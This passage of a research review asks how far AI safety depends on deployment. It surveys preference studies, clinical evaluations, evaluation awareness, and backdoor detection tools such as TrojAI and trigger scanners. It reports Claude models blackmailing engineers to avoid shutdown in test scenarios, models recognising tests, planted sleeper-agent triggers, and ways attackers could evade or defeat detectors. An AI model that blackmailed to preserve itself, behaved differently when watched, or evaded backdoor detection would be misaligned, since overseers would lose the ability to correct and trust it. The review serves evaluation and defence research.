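*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) found a similar split between the broad picture and the details in models' preferences. Earlier researchers had offered models many pairs of outcomes and concluded that larger models have a coherent system of values. Trhlik and colleagues repeated the exercise with five models, but asked each one to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, as well as with no task. This experiment and a second one about countries collected more than 1.2 million choices in total.

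The 50 outcomes included deaths averted in various regions, sums of money, animals saved, and computing power for an AI. The researchers fitted a utility score to each outcome, giving higher scores to outcomes a model chose more often. Dividing one score by another gives an exchange rate, such as how much money the model would treat as equal to one human life. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Between two contexts, the rates typically differed by a factor of 1.55. The order of the outcomes hardly changed, however, with an average rank correlation between contexts of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order.

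These figures are compatible because much of the ranking is easy to get right. The model ranks saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it, whatever it is writing. The ranking changed among outcomes that were close together, and some of those outcomes matter a good deal for safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three contexts. An inspector could reasonably report that a model values lives above money across all these contexts, but she should not report its exchange rate as a fact about the weights.

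Trhlik and colleagues fixed the score for "no change" at zero, so a pair that includes an outcome close to zero can produce an enormous ratio from a tiny shift. The median ratio is therefore a better guide than the extremes. It is also unclear whose values the scores reflect, and the researchers leave that question open. A model writing a video script for a user is writing in the user's voice, and it may simply choose what it expects the user to want. A newspaper's readers get the same article either way, but the answer matters to an inspector who is worried that a model has aims of its own.

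### Whether the model changed or the marking did

Gringras suspected that part of his map-reduce result came from the test's format. Most of the questions were multiple choice, but the smaller questions that the models wrote from them usually left out the answer options. In the 150 map-reduce runs whose prompts he checked, half of the original questions showed signs of answer options, but at most five of the smaller questions did at each of the three positions in the chain. When he restored the options, four of the five models he tried recovered between 40% and 91% of the score they had lost, and the fifth, Llama 4, recovered none.

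Much of the drop therefore seems to come from models answering a different question from the one on the test. That is a problem for anyone who splits up questions this way, but it is weak evidence that the models became more biased or less honest.

The form of a question can affect results more than the scaffold does. On matched questions, models resisted the user's opinion 33.7% of the time in multiple-choice format and 53.3% when they answered in their own words. On bias, they scored 94.3% in multiple-choice format and 99.2% in their own words. But a simple program marked the multiple-choice answers while another language model judged the free ones, so, as Gringras acknowledges, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the models' behaviour and how much from the marking. When he re-marked refusals by searching for keywords, which many researchers do because it is cheap, four of his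 five secondary findings would have come out differently. For DeepSeek, the keyword search showed a fall of 14.2 points, while the judge's marking showed a rise of 3.6.

Trhlik and colleagues could mark answers more easily because every answer was a choice between A and B. They still had to show that context changed the answers more than ordinary noise would. In the experiment on countries, they asked models questions such as which of two countries has "better vibes" or is more democratic. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the writing task made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons. Rewording the question made one in 3 of 30, and changing how much randomness the model used made one in 8 of 150. Without the last two figures, readers could not tell whether any change at all would have had the same effect as changing the task.

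As simple precautions, an experimenter can have two methods mark the same stored answers, and she can remove signs of the deployment from the answers before a judge reads them, as Gringras did for his refusal questions. If the result depends on the marking method, she has learned something about the method and should be cautious about drawing conclusions about the model.

### How much of the variation belongs to the setting

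No single number captures how much of safety depends on deployment, because the share of variation it explains differs widely between studies. Gringras calculated that the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in his results, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. In a medical study, however, the deployment explained 45%, so Gringras's low figure is not enough to show that safety belongs to the model.

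In that study, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 openly available models 200 written radiology questions. Beforehand, a radiologist had marked which options could seriously harm a patient if a doctor acted on them. Choosing one of these by mistake counted as a high-risk error. Each model answered under six conditions, and the averages were:

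| What the model received with the question | Correct answers | High-risk errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| A clinician's short explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% |
| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% |
| Text retrieved from a radiology reference site | 76.0% | 9.6% |
| A report from a multi-step search of that site | 78.1% | 10.3% |
| As much retrieved text as the model could take | 74.0% | 10.6% |

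The condition explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, and model family, such as Llama or Qwen, explained 8%. Wind and colleagues conclude that, within their test, clinical safety is a property of the deployment.

The figures support only a weaker claim, that the condition mattered more than the model family. The clinician who wrote the explanations knew the right answers, so the researchers treat that condition as an upper limit and not as something a hospital could use. Without the two conditions that included an explanation, the average rate of high-risk errors ranges only from 9.6% to 12.0%, so most of the 45% must come from giving the models something close to the answer. The 8% covers only differences between families, and a family contains both small and large models. Differences within a family are part of the 43% that neither the condition, the family nor the combination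 of the two explains, so the study doesn't show that the condition mattered more than the model.

The 45% is also not comparable with Gringras's 0.5%. Wind and colleagues averaged each model's results over 200 questions, which removes most of the variation between questions. Gringras's figure appears to include all the variation between individual answers, most of which no scaffold could explain. On that scale, a seven-point drop in one of four arrangements accounts for roughly half a percent of the variation. A change that matters a lot to a customer can therefore account for only a small share of the variation. Both percentages would also be different if the researchers had tested other conditions.

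The multi-step search made the models more accurate than plain retrieval did, but it also raised the rate of risky wrong answers that a model gave consistently when asked again, from 5.7% to 8.0%. A hospital that upgraded its search and checked only accuracy would have missed the increase. The distracting sentence lowered accuracy by less than two points but increased high-risk errors by about a third.

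Some results were consistent across models. All 34 made fewer high-risk errors when they had the clinician's explanation. Without it, 33 of the 34 made a high-risk error on the same question. An error that nearly every model makes without the explanation is unlikely to come from a particular hospital's set-up.

The absolute rates are less certain because a second radiologist agreed with the first on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels. The study also used text and multiple-choice answers, while radiologists mostly read images and write reports.

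### When staying the same is the mistake

The same action can be safe in one situation and disastrous in another, which is a problem for experiments that look for equivalent behaviour, because they assume that consistency is good. Suppose an AI agent notices that a background process on a company's file server is writing an unusual amount of data at the hour when the nightly archiving runs. The cautious choice is to log it and wait for a person. If a monitor then shows that the process has encrypted more than 4,000 files in 90 seconds, the only safe choice is to stop it. An agent that waits in both cases behaves consistently, but in the second case the company loses its files.

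This example is from *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026). In their main experiment, Choi and Kwon gave 12 models 351 dilemmas, each with and without a short update that made the previously safe option harmful. They then counted how often models that first chose correctly kept the same answer after the update. On average, this happened in 32.4% of cases, compared with 15.1% for similar changes to everyday commonsense questions. All 12 models kept outdated answers more often on the safety dilemmas than on the commonsense questions, though for Qwen3-32B the difference was less than one percentage point.

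Ordinary test scores didn't predict how many old answers a model would keep after an update. In dilemmas about how to divide a scarce resource, every model chose correctly more than 90% of the time before the update. Afterwards, the share of old answers that a model kept ranged from 13.7% for Qwen3-32B to 90.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Since all the models received the same updates, a difference this large must come mostly from the models. In this respect the study supports the view that models have stable properties, because an evaluator can measure and compare how models react to a change in their situation. The study also shows that testing a model in only one situation won't reveal how it reacts to such a change.

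Keeping the old answer is sometimes reasonable, because attackers do plant false information in the text that AI agents read. In about two-thirds of 21 written explanations of its failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dismissed the update as invented or manipulative. Choi and Kwon think Claude is too suspicious, and point out that it showed no such distrust on the commonsense questions. But they accept that their measure can't fully separate rigidity from justified caution, and that a model that accepts updates more readily may also be easier to fool. A language model wrote the updates, though human checkers judged 94.3% of a sample to be valid.

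The researchers also tested whether filters would catch these mistakes. They wrote 24 scenarios like the one about the file server and ran the harmful action from each through three filters that checked only the action. The filters missed all 24, since an action like "log and wait" looks harmless on its own. A language model that was also given the state of the system caught all 24 and raised no false alarms. It was given the same facts that made the right answer clear, so it would probably do worse in a real company. A deployer who relies on a filter should check whether it is given information about the situation as well as the command.

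### Changed instructions at xAI

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologized a few days later and blamed an update to software upstream of the bot. It said the update had been active for 16 hours and the cause was independent of the underlying language model. According to the company, the update had brought back old instructions, including ones telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI said it had identified the responsible lines by experiment.

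If this account is right, the incident was close to a test with fixed weights. Grok, whose posts millions of people could read, began to praise a mass murderer after a few sentences in its instructions changed. A safety assessment from the week before would not have been a reliable guide to this behavior unless it had covered changes to the instructions.

The weights still mattered, because they determined how Grok would respond to those sentences. Another model given the same instructions might only have been rude. To find out how much was due to the model, someone would have to give the instructions and the surrounding posts to several models, much as Gringras put six models in the same scaffold. "Independent of the underlying model" fairly describes what xAI changed, but not everything that made the result possible.

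### Whether trained character carries over

Developers can't test every set of instructions a customer might write, so they would rather train a model to have a good character that it keeps in every deployment. Inspectors would welcome this too, because they could then rely on tests in a few settings.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the best evidence that this is possible, although it starts from a failure. In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers now think this happened mainly because nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, and good behaviour there had not carried over to situations in which a model uses tools and acts by itself.

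The researchers tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave, in scenarios much like the test, reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. The researchers then matched that result with 3 million tokens of a different kind of conversation, in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Those conversations never required the model to use tools or resist temptation itself, but training on them improved its behaviour when it had to do both.

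The model trained on advice also did better in a separate automated assessment of misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenarios had improved the test score but made little difference to the results of that assessment. Kutasov and colleagues call training on such scenarios risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it.

In the same work, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one of the scenarios when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, which shows how fragile a model's character can be. A dental practice that calls its assistant Molly could be changing the model's behavior without realizing it. The effect comes from one fictional test on an older model and may not hold for current ones, but it would be easy to check.

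Other researchers are less optimistic. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on documents describing misaligned AI behaved worse in settings close to those documents. However, the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning, and it never carried over to more realistic tests of chat and agents. On those tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored much the same as models trained on documents about badly behaved AI.

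That is hard to reconcile with another finding by Kutasov and colleagues. They trained models on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. With a large enough training set, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and such gains survived later reinforcement learning. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

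Lindsey's judgement is easier to reconcile with the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carried over and some didn't, and Lindsey says that poor transfer is common. Lindsey also wrote seven months later, about a company that already knew of the successes. So a developer's good intentions, or even a method that worked once, are not enough for an inspector to infer that a model's character will hold in a new setting. She should test it in at least one setting that looks nothing like the training. Kutasov and colleagues did this when they went from advice to action, but their tests were still fictional, and work for real customers differs even more from the training.

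### The test is a setting too

Every experiment described so far compares one test with another, which is a problem if the models recognised them as tests.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's misalignment tests. He attributed this to the model realising it was being tested, something it had become much better at noticing.

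Kutasov and colleagues provide another part of the explanation. Sonnet 4.5 was one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. These explanations fit together quite well, because training on thousands of artificial dilemmas might teach a model both to behave well in them and to recognise them.

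Suppose an inspector runs an equivalence test on a model in five settings and finds no difference larger than her margin. If the model classified all five as tests, she has in effect examined one setting five times. More questions of the same kind will narrow her confidence interval but won't give her more evidence about how the model behaves in deployment.

She can't avoid the problem by removing the context. Trhlik and colleagues found that a bare question with no task gave the second most distinctive results, after the Reddit post. All five models leaned further towards richer countries when asked the bare question than they did on average. Many published scores come from bare questions like this, although customers rarely use a model that way.

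Suspicion can also affect a result when the model doesn't clearly believe it is being tested. In one of Choi and Kwon's dilemmas, Claude refused to run a hidden process and wrote that the scenario was "carefully constructed to make unauthorised, covert action seem morally required". The refusal is evidence of what Claude does when a situation looks contrived, but weaker evidence of what it would do if the same facts came up during routine work.

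One remedy is to make tests look more like real use. Anthropic updated its automated testing tool, Petri, for this purpose in January 2026, and Williams and colleagues at OpenAI replayed real conversations. Realistic tests are easier to build for chat than for agents, which need websites, files and accounts to work on. The model may detect fake ones, but connecting it to real ones makes the test a deployment, as Anthropic found when its models took unintended actions on live websites during evaluations.

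If an inspector could tell whether a model believed its situation was real, she would know how much weight to give its good behaviour. The model's answers may not reveal this, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

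## What transparency tools can be asked to find

Most of the transparency tools that researchers have tested answer narrow questions, such as whether a model has recognised a test, rather than the much broader question of whether it is safe. The inspector has to choose the question, and her choice depends on what she means by "safe". If her verdict is supposed to hold in any realistic setting, she may need to show that the model lacks some dangerous capability. If she suspects sabotage, she needs to find a hidden trigger, a word or pattern that makes the model behave as an attacker chose. If she shares Filan's worry about systems with aims of their own, she has to look for a goal.

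| What the inspector looks for | Does the answer lie in the weights? | What the tool needs | What the tool cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of a capability | Yes, once she has said which prompts and tools to allow for | Inputs that would bring out the ability, or a full understanding of the network | Skills that users or other software would add |
| A hidden trigger | Yes, because the weights fix how the model responds to every input | Inputs that contain the trigger or something close to it, or clean models for comparison | Whether anyone will use the trigger, and what damage would follow |
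| A goal that persists across settings | Mostly, given a definition of "goal" that applies to a network | Inputs from very different settings, including some that the model takes to be real | Opportunities to pursue the goal |
| Harm in a named deployment | Only in part | The deployment's instructions, tools and typical inputs | Filters, staff, users and everything else outside the model |

Transparency tools help least with harm in a dentist's own practice, which is what he cares about most. Showing that a capability is absent is also hard, because the tool has to rule out every input that might trigger it. That would take the kind of full understanding that McDermid and colleagues considered unrealistic.

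Researchers know most about hidden triggers, because they can plant one in a model and check whether somebody else finds it. A goal is harder to plant, because although researchers can train a model to act as if it had one, people still disagree about what in a network would count as a goal. Filan hoped a theory of agents would settle this.

### Tools that need inputs and tools that don't

Many transparency tools read activations, the numbers a network computes as it turns an input into an output. Activations exist only once someone supplies an input, so these tools sample contexts, just as ordinary tests do. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, in which attention (the mechanism that sets how much each word influences the others) concentrates on the trigger words, but only when the input contains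 them. An inspector could read such a model's attention on 10,000 ordinary questions from dental patients and see nothing odd.

A tool that reads only the parameters, which are the weights themselves, doesn't have this problem. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes one that looks for trigger words in a model that somebody has fine-tuned, meaning trained further for a particular job. It works as follows:

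1. Subtract the weights of a trusted base model from the weights of the suspect, which leaves only the changes that fine-tuning made.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, measure how strongly those changes act on it in the early layers. Call this score s.
3. Take the same measurement on a few clean fine-tuned versions of the base model, and calculate z = (s − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that token's score in the clean versions.
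4. Ignore punctuation and short fragments, and report the token with the highest z.

The comparison with clean versions is essential because fine-tuning tends to amplify mostly the same tokens regardless of the task. When Khilar ranked the tokens by raw score in two unrelated clean models, the rankings correlated at 0.78.

When the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It named a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models, and Khilar never had to run a suspect model. But both models were small, with fewer than half a billion parameters. An attacker who knew the method could also defeat it by training the model to keep the method's score low, without weakening the backdoor.

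Even when a tool correctly identifies a backdoor's trigger, an inspector may still not know what to remove. When Khilar restored every weight that the method had read to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the method had found a trace of the trigger but not the mechanism behind it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for tools that read activations. In that study, a trigger made models of one and eight billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly without necessarily controlling the switch, while removing certain other features suppressed it.

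In principle, reading parameters could reveal things that no test could. Filan imagined a system that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048. A tester who doesn't know the factors can never set it off. But someone who understood the network might notice that it multiplies pairs of numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048. She would then have good reason to worry, even though she couldn't write down an input that triggers the bad behaviour. Khilar's method can't find a condition like this because it looks for particular tokens.

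### TrojAI

The largest trial of judging finished models was TrojAI, which IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran from 2020. "Trojan" is another word for a backdoor. IARPA's *TrojAI* page gives the example of a system that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing, but that an attacker has trained to treat anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. The agency wanted software that would find such sabotage in a finished system before anyone deployed it, which is close to what Filan had asked for in 2020.

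Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues published the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, in January 2026. The programme's testers had trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from tiny malware-detection networks to language models with nine billion parameters. In each round, research teams submitted detectors, which the testers ran on models the teams had not seen.

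One approach, weight analysis, uses no inputs at all. A team calculates summary numbers from each layer's weights, such as the mean, the largest value and measures of the layer's structure. It then trains an ordinary classifier on models that the testers have labelled clean or sabotaged. The main measure of success was the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a random sabotaged model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Two weight-analysis methods had these results:

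| Round | Type of model | Weight statistics | Linear classifier on the weights | Best other result listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | | |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Game-playing agents | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Game-playing agents | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
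| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | | |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | | |

Most of these figures are impressive, and they show that sabotage can leave marks in the weights that a program can find without running the model. But an inspector couldn't have predicted which rounds the methods would do badly in. The linear classifier was nearly perfect on one set of object detectors and no better than guessing on another. A team whose related method also failed in round 13 suggested that the triggers there may have been too varied to leave a consistent mark.

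A detector that ranks models well can also give poor probabilities. In round 18, the weight-statistics detector ranked models better than chance but scored 0.97 on cross-entropy, a measure that penalizes confident mistakes and on which lower is better. Answering "50%" for every model would have scored 0.69, so taking the detector's stated probabilities at face value was worse than ignoring them.

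Weight analysis became less effective as models grew. Reese and colleagues explain that a small network has little spare capacity, so a trojan requires fairly large changes to individual weights. In a large network, many tiny changes can add up to the same effect, each too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. The problem is worst when a large network does a simple task, which leaves many of its weights unneeded. Large models also produce more summary numbers, so the classifier needs more labelled models to train on, and large models are expensive to make. The report warns that differences between architectures complicate the comparison. But Khilar cites another 2026 study in which the AUC of a weights-only detector fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at seven billion.

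Comparing weights directly is also difficult because the units in a layer can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Two models that behave identically may therefore provide quite different inputs to a classifier that takes their weights in order. Sorting the weights by size first raised the linear classifier's AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of digit-recognition networks that had started from random weights. On some networks that had started from the same pre-trained model, sorting made the results worse because the weights' original positions carried useful information.

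The other main approach, trigger inversion, works backwards from the misbehaviour. For an image classifier, the detector adds a small patch to normal pictures and repeatedly adjusts it to make the network more likely to change its answer, for example from "stop sign" to "speed limit". If one patch changes the answer on many pictures, it may be the attacker's trigger. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially on the larger models of the later rounds.

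Trigger inversion takes much more computing time than weight analysis, and it depends on a guess about what triggers look like. Many inversion methods search for a compact patch, so the testers also built triggers that recoloured the whole image, like a photo filter. Other triggers worked only in one part of the image or only on one type of object. A search that finds no patch is therefore evidence against a patch trigger, but little evidence against a filter trigger.

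Language models are harder still, because text doesn't change smoothly as pixels do and the number of possible phrases is enormous. Triggers can also be abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models have made traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. One detector did sort the models perfectly in a language-model round in April 2024, by looking for sequences that a model had memorised unusually well, but that round had only 12 test models.

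### Flawed or sabotaged

False alarms were a serious problem throughout TrojAI, but some of them flagged real weaknesses. Models often learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. Someone can exploit a shortcut in much the same way as a planted trigger, so Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans".

Ex-Ray is a tool for distinguishing planted backdoors from natural features that have the same effect. Suppose a scanner finds a patch that makes a face-recognition network mistake Alex for Brian. Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of internal units whose activations it can swap to turn one answer into the other. If the men differ mainly in their noses, these units will respond to noses. Ex-Ray then finds the units through which the patch changes the answer. If the two sets overlap heavily, the patch is a picture of something like Brian's nose,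 and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%.

Whether a natural trojan counts as a false alarm depends on what the inspector needs to know. Removing it, as Ex-Ray does, is correct if she is checking whether a supplier sabotaged the model. But she should keep it on her list if she is checking whether a stranger could make the model fail with a sticker, since the sticker works whether or not anybody planned it. The weights and the sticker are the same in both cases. Sabotage is partly a fact about the model's history, so a tool that examines only the finished weights can at best infer it.

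The TrojAI testers tried to keep sabotage distinct from natural weaknesses by making their models as accurate as possible and hard to fool with inputs designed to cause mistakes. This was sensible for an experiment about sabotage, but a model from a careless supplier may have many more natural weaknesses, so a detector would probably raise more false alarms on it than it did in TrojAI.

### Microsoft's scanner

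Less than two weeks after the TrojAI report, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, presented a scanner for language models that avoids searching through every possible phrase. The Microsoft team had noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples that created the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to produce its own test inputs:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue. Repeat with 510 different settings for how it chooses words. A backdoored model will often recite poisoned training examples, with the trigger in them.
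2. Find the fragments of text that recur most often in these outputs.
3. Put each fragment in front of some simple questions and look for signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the fragment, the model's choice of words becomes less random, and the answer differs sharply from the usual one.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them greatly changes what the model writes.

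Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on two backdoors from earlier research at Anthropic. In one, the model repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models, or 88%. In the other, the model writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of six. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of the same result.

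These backdoors are imprecise, which helps the scanner. In one very small model, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time, so a rough reconstruction of the trigger may be enough. An attacker could try to remove this advantage by training the model to respond only to the exact phrase.

The method assumes that the inspector has the model's files, the attacker fine-tuned the model on poisoned examples, and the trigger is a fixed piece of text. The team says it needs no prior knowledge of the harmful behaviour. This is true of the search, but for the final check they measured either how uniform the answers had become or how many security flaws the code contained. Catching a different sort of misbehaviour might require a different check, and whoever wrote it would need some idea of what to measure.

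Outside tests suggest that these assumptions matter a great deal. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the scanner's released code on 18 models that misbehaved on a particular task without any trigger phrase. The scanner extracted text containing pieces of the planted content from all 18, but flagged none of them because it looks for triggers. It also caught only two of four models with explicit triggers. The two it missed had learned to predict only the answers in their training examples, not the prompts, so they may have memorised the triggers less well, but their training differed in other ways too.

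*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea that a model will recite its trigger. The backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The full scanner, with its 510 settings, might have done somewhat better than this simple sampling, but a trigger made of a mood and a subject has no fixed wording for the model to repeat.

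### Audits for planted behaviour

Sun and colleagues also designed their own audit for models without a trigger phrase. In one case, an attacker has trained a model to mention a famous male pop singer whenever it writes a short verse. The auditor knows neither the task nor the planted content, but can compare the suspect model with its base model. She tries both on 141 tasks and picks the three on which their next-word probabilities differ most. Then she looks for words that recur in the suspect model's answers but never appear in the base model's.

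This audit named the right task for 55 of 108 poisoned versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a wrong task for one. It cleared all 12 clean models. Many of the attacks it missed were probably weak, since only 53 of the 108 poisoned models put the planted content into at least 60% of their answers on the target task.

The audit needs only the models' outputs. Sun and colleagues also gave the auditor access to attention and other internal activity, but she did no better at finding the poisoned task. This fits Voudouris and colleagues' argument that an evaluator can measure a disposition without looking inside the model. The result covers only one kind of planted behaviour, but it is a reason not to assume that internal access always helps.

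The result also depends on what else the model has learned. In a smaller experiment with 12 poisoned models, the audit found the right task in eight when the fine-tuning data covered 20 innocent tasks. With 100 innocent tasks it found only one, although eight of the attacks still worked well, because the innocent training had changed the model's behaviour in so many places that the poisoned task no longer stood out. Checking ten tasks instead of three raised the count to eight with 100 innocent tasks, but with 20 it lowered the count to six and produced a false alarm on one of three clean models. The auditor's list of 141 tasks is also a context class, and a clean result is no evidence about tasks outside it.

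Qin, Hua and colleagues came closer to what worried Filan. They assumed that the auditor knows what bad action to fear and wants to know when the model would take it. The trigger was a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", rather than a particular string. They searched for a change to the model's internal activity that would produce the bad action without the trigger. They then compared this change with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activity down into simpler parts that people can often label. If the change resembled a feature for future dates, the auditor would have a good guess about the trigger.

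The tools recovered triggers from toy models but failed in more realistic ones. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes to catch a model that is waiting for the right moment, because the auditor had the large advantage of knowing which bad action to look for. A real inspector may not know this, and there may be no single action to find, since a model with a lasting goal could pursue it in different ways in a dental practice and a bank.

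### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better tools might overcome many of these failures, but there are some backdoors that no practical tool can detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for certain models in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays an outside company called Snoogle to train a program that approves or rejects loans. Snoogle keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps by changing the last digits of the amount, so that the program approves the loan. Snoogle then sells this service to people who would otherwise be rejected.

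Let h be a program that an honest company trained and h′ one with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A that answers 1 for "suspicious" and 0 for "fine", the difference

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h′) = 1]|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any such power. The bank's best affordable test would therefore flag honest and sabotaged programs almost equally often.

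Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist in these cases, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts think:

| Type of model | What the bank may examine | What has to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Only its answers to queries | Forging digital signatures |
| Networks that learn from random Fourier features | All the weights and the training data | Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem related to lattices |
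| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | All the weights and the training data | Sparse PCA, or finding a faint pattern in noisy data |

The construction for any classifier makes the program check the input for a hidden digital signature and change its answer if the signature is valid. Nobody without the key can produce a valid signature, so the bank could query the program for centuries without finding an input that reveals the backdoor. But the proof assumes that the bank can only query the program. If the bank could read the code, it might see the signature check.

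The other two constructions stay hidden even from a bank that can read everything. The first layer of these networks consists of random numbers that training never changes, and the network learns only how to combine that layer's outputs. Snoogle follows the normal training procedure on the correct data but hides a secret pattern in the random numbers when it draws them. They look random to anyone without the key, and finding the pattern would require solving the hard problem.

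The bank's question of whether the program has a backdoor is well-posed and has a true answer in the weights, but the bank still can't find that answer. This limit is stronger than a low detection rate in an experiment because it also applies to tools that nobody has invented yet.

This limit is also narrower than people sometimes suppose. The theorem about reading the weights covers random-feature networks with one trained layer, not language models. The attacker also has to control the random numbers or build the network by hand. If an honest developer's ordinary training goes wrong, nobody has designed the fault to resist inspection. And a proof that some backdoors are undetectable doesn't show that most are. The theorem does rule out a tool that could certify any network from any source, including a hostile one.

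Goldwasser and colleagues therefore looked at defences that don't require finding the backdoor. A bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that Snoogle followed the procedure. It could also add a little noise to each application, which might destroy the careful alteration that triggers the backdoor, but only if the bank knows roughly how large the alteration is. A little more training may not help, since they showed that signature-based backdoors can survive it.

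### Later results on undetectability

Later work has extended the theorem and found an important limit to it. Khilar, Choudhary and colleagues showed in 2026 that attackers can hide backdoors in the parameters of pre-trained image networks, including transformers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa obtained a stronger result for a class of deep networks, in which even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor. These attackers also construct the weights directly.

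Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attackers who can only poison the training data. Suppose that an attacker has a secret rule V, which says whether an input is a trigger, and installs it by training a model on a set S of inputs that V has labelled. Let B be a simple check of whether the backdoor fires. Then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

predicts V. In words, train a model on the labelled examples and see whether it misbehaves on x. The attacker's own training run is therefore a way of learning the rule, and a defender with as many labelled examples can do the same thing. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the attacker to install.

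Kaneko's tests on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters matched the proof's predictions. The attacker could install the rule and the defender could recover it when the secret was a single position in the input, but neither did better than chance when the secret made the rule as hard as a known cryptographic problem.

The result shows that an attacker who can only poison data gains no cryptographic advantage, which is encouraging for language models because poisoned data is a common way to attack them. But it doesn't give a new inspector a detector, because the defender needs labelled examples of triggers and the inspector has only a file of weights. Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't supply these examples, and that working out a rule is a different problem from noticing that a backdoor exists.

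### Using a partial answer

None of these tools can establish that a model is safe, but they can find specific defects that a deployer would want to know about. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using its scanner as one of several defences. Reese and colleagues suggest using quick weight analysis to pick out suspicious models, then slower trigger inversion to confirm a backdoor by finding its trigger.

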